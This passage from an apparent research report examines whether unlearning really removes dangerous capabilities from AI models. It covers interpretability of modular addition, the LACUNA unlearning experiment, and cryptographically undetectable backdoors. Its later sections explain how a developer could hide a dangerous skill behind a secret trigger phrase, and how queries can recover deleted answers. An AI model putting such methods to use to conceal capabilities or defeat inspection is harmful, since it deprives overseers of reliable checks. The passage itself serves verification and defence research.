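The result is less of an obstacle to removing a dangerous capability, because a developer who only wants the model to be incapable doesn't have to find the one correct set of weights. In the threshold example, any badly wrong threshold would do. Matching a model that never trained on the full set would still take at least as much information as deleting examples, and the developer often has only a sample of that set.

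### Two ways to add on a circle

To check for a capability directly, a tester would have to recognise the mechanism that produces it. Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out such mechanisms in detail. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two different mechanisms for it in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

Both place the numbers round a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock method turns the first number's angle by the second number's angle to reach the position of the sum. To do this, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using the school formula

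cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 5 add to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from 9 to 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre, and 7 + 11 is also 6 modulo 12. Each line through the centre therefore corresponds to one answer, like a cut across a pizza. The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

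Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned from the same data. Some networks used several methods in parallel. A tester who looked only for the Clock could wrongly conclude that a network using the Pizza can't add, and a developer who disabled one method might leave another working. The function-way-result test from patent law might treat a Clock network and a Pizza network as different, but a safety test should treat them as equally able to add.

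The evidence may support several explanations of how a single network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also fit the network's internal activity. The usual criteria for a good explanation didn't single out one explanation in these cases.

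Some researchers suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. That standard works for finding a capability. If a tester identifies a mechanism for addition and removing it stops the network from adding, the explanation is useful even if another would have worked as well. Proving that a capability is absent is harder because the tester has to rule out every mechanism that could produce it, including ones nobody has described.

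### Whether unlearning changes the right weights

Testers usually don't know where a language model stores a fact, so they can't check whether unlearning changed the right weights. Using another method to find the fact doesn't help much, because nobody knows whether that method is right. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding where to put the facts before the model learned them.

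Researchers continued training two open-weight models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group was assigned a random 5% of the eligible weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. Ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. Shares of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the details. Three groups supplied the facts to forget, and the other three the facts to keep.

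Boglioni and colleagues then tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, whereas AlphaEdit and MemFlex first select which parts of the model to change. For comparison, the researchers also tested an "oracle" version of a simple gradient method that could change only the weights known to hold the target facts.

Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher for change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Random changes would get a precision of 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried several ways of scoring change and used the best result for each method. The table shows the results for driving licence numbers in the smaller model. The second and third columns give the share of the correct answers' tokens that the model still predicted.

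| Method | Facts to forget (%) | Facts to keep (%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 64.9 | 81.7 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.9 | 100.0 | 0.516 |
| Oracle | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.914 |

Judged by outputs alone, MemFlex and SimNPO look almost as good as the oracle. But although the outputs suggested that the facts had been forgotten, the three ordinary methods had not concentrated their changes on the weights that held those facts. Across both models and all four kinds of personal detail, they scored between 0.500 and 0.516 for precision, compared with 0.910 to 0.915 for the oracle.

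Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models a little further on personal details that weren't in either set, and asked about each forgotten person up to 200 times. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the oracle did. Changing the right weights seems to help, but a model can pass this test even if those weights haven't been changed.

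Some of SimNPO's resistance may come from general damage to the model. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5. A model that has lost that much general ability may also be worse at recalling personal details.

The artificial set-up puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage, because they look for whole components of a network, while the facts were in individual weights scattered at random. But when Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the components each method had chosen, they found no improvement. They also accept that ordinary training may not store knowledge in any small set of weights. That is especially likely for a broad skill like writing malware. They suggest confining sensitive material to chosen weights during training, as Shilov and colleagues did, instead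 of trying to find it afterwards.

The experiment also shows that someone without the list can learn little from the weights. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the reserved weights from their values. It scored 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random guessing scored 0.438.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Better tools might eventually locate ordinary knowledge, but they couldn't find everything a dishonest developer might hide. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud-detection model. The model is 90% accurate, but the seller knows a secret way to alter the spelling of an address so that any fraudulent return passes.

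The theorem shows that any test that could tell the altered model from an honest one would also break an encryption method that experts believe is secure. For some kinds of model, this is true even if the tester can inspect the weights. A developer could use a similar method to hide a dangerous skill that appears only when the user enters a secret phrase. The theorem covers deliberate attacks and particular constructions, so it doesn't imply that ordinary unlearned models contain undetectable skills. But it means that inspection can't be a general guarantee against a developer who wants to deceive the inspector.

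### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues explain how a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them, and compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. They start from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 113 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 50 + 40, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 50 + 30 and 40 − 30. These give 80 and 10, so the user asks for 80 + 10 and gets 90. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. By repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error very unlikely without learning which inputs are faulty.

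The same trick would recover the deleted answers from a network that has unlearned only its forget set, because the network can still add in general. Suppose it adds correctly except for the 1,277 sums in the forget set, one of which is 50 + 40. A user can add 83 instead of subtracting 30, because the two are the same modulo 113. If the forget set is a random tenth of the table, the three sums the trick needs are all outside it about 73% of the time, and the user can try another random number if they aren't.

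An attacker could stop this simple version from working by making the program fail on just the 113 sums that equal 90, under 1% of the table, because the last step always adds two numbers with that total. Goldwasser and colleagues designed more careful methods for machine learning, which query the model only on inputs that are each random when taken alone, and do the final calculation outside the model.

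Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, and an attacker has made the model return 0 instead of 32 when x = 10. The defender queries the model on two random inputs, 4 and 7, and gets 14 and 23. The straight line through these points gives 32 at x = 10. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, which protects against the occasional pair that includes a corrupted input. With many input variables, small errors grow when the defender extends the line. For the basic method to guarantee an error of at most δ with n variables, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n), or a twenty-thousandth of δ when n is 1,000.

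Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Their guarantees need two main assumptions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with a modest number of correctly labelled examples.
- The task must have one of these known structures, with inputs that follow a known distribution. The methods above assume that all inputs in the allowed range are equally likely. The attacker may control the model but not the task.

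They assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. But they prove that for tasks with no structure, querying the suspect model is essentially no better than relearning the task from examples.

Language models don't obviously meet the second assumption. No known formula gives the right reply to one prompt from the replies to other, random prompts. Users' prompts aren't evenly spread over all possible strings, and many questions have more than one good answer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether useful structure of this kind is common in real data, and whether access to the weights would help.

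A dangerous capability also differs from the backdoors in these proofs. The methods in the proofs keep the model's accurate behavior on most inputs and remove the exceptions. If a model has learned biology well, its ability to help with a pathogen may be part of that accurate behavior, and the methods would then preserve it.

Lee and colleagues' distillation method is a more practical way to remove something from a language model without locating it, because the new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs. A backdoor that never affects those outputs probably wouldn't carry over to the new network either, but there is no proof of this, unlike the mathematical results.
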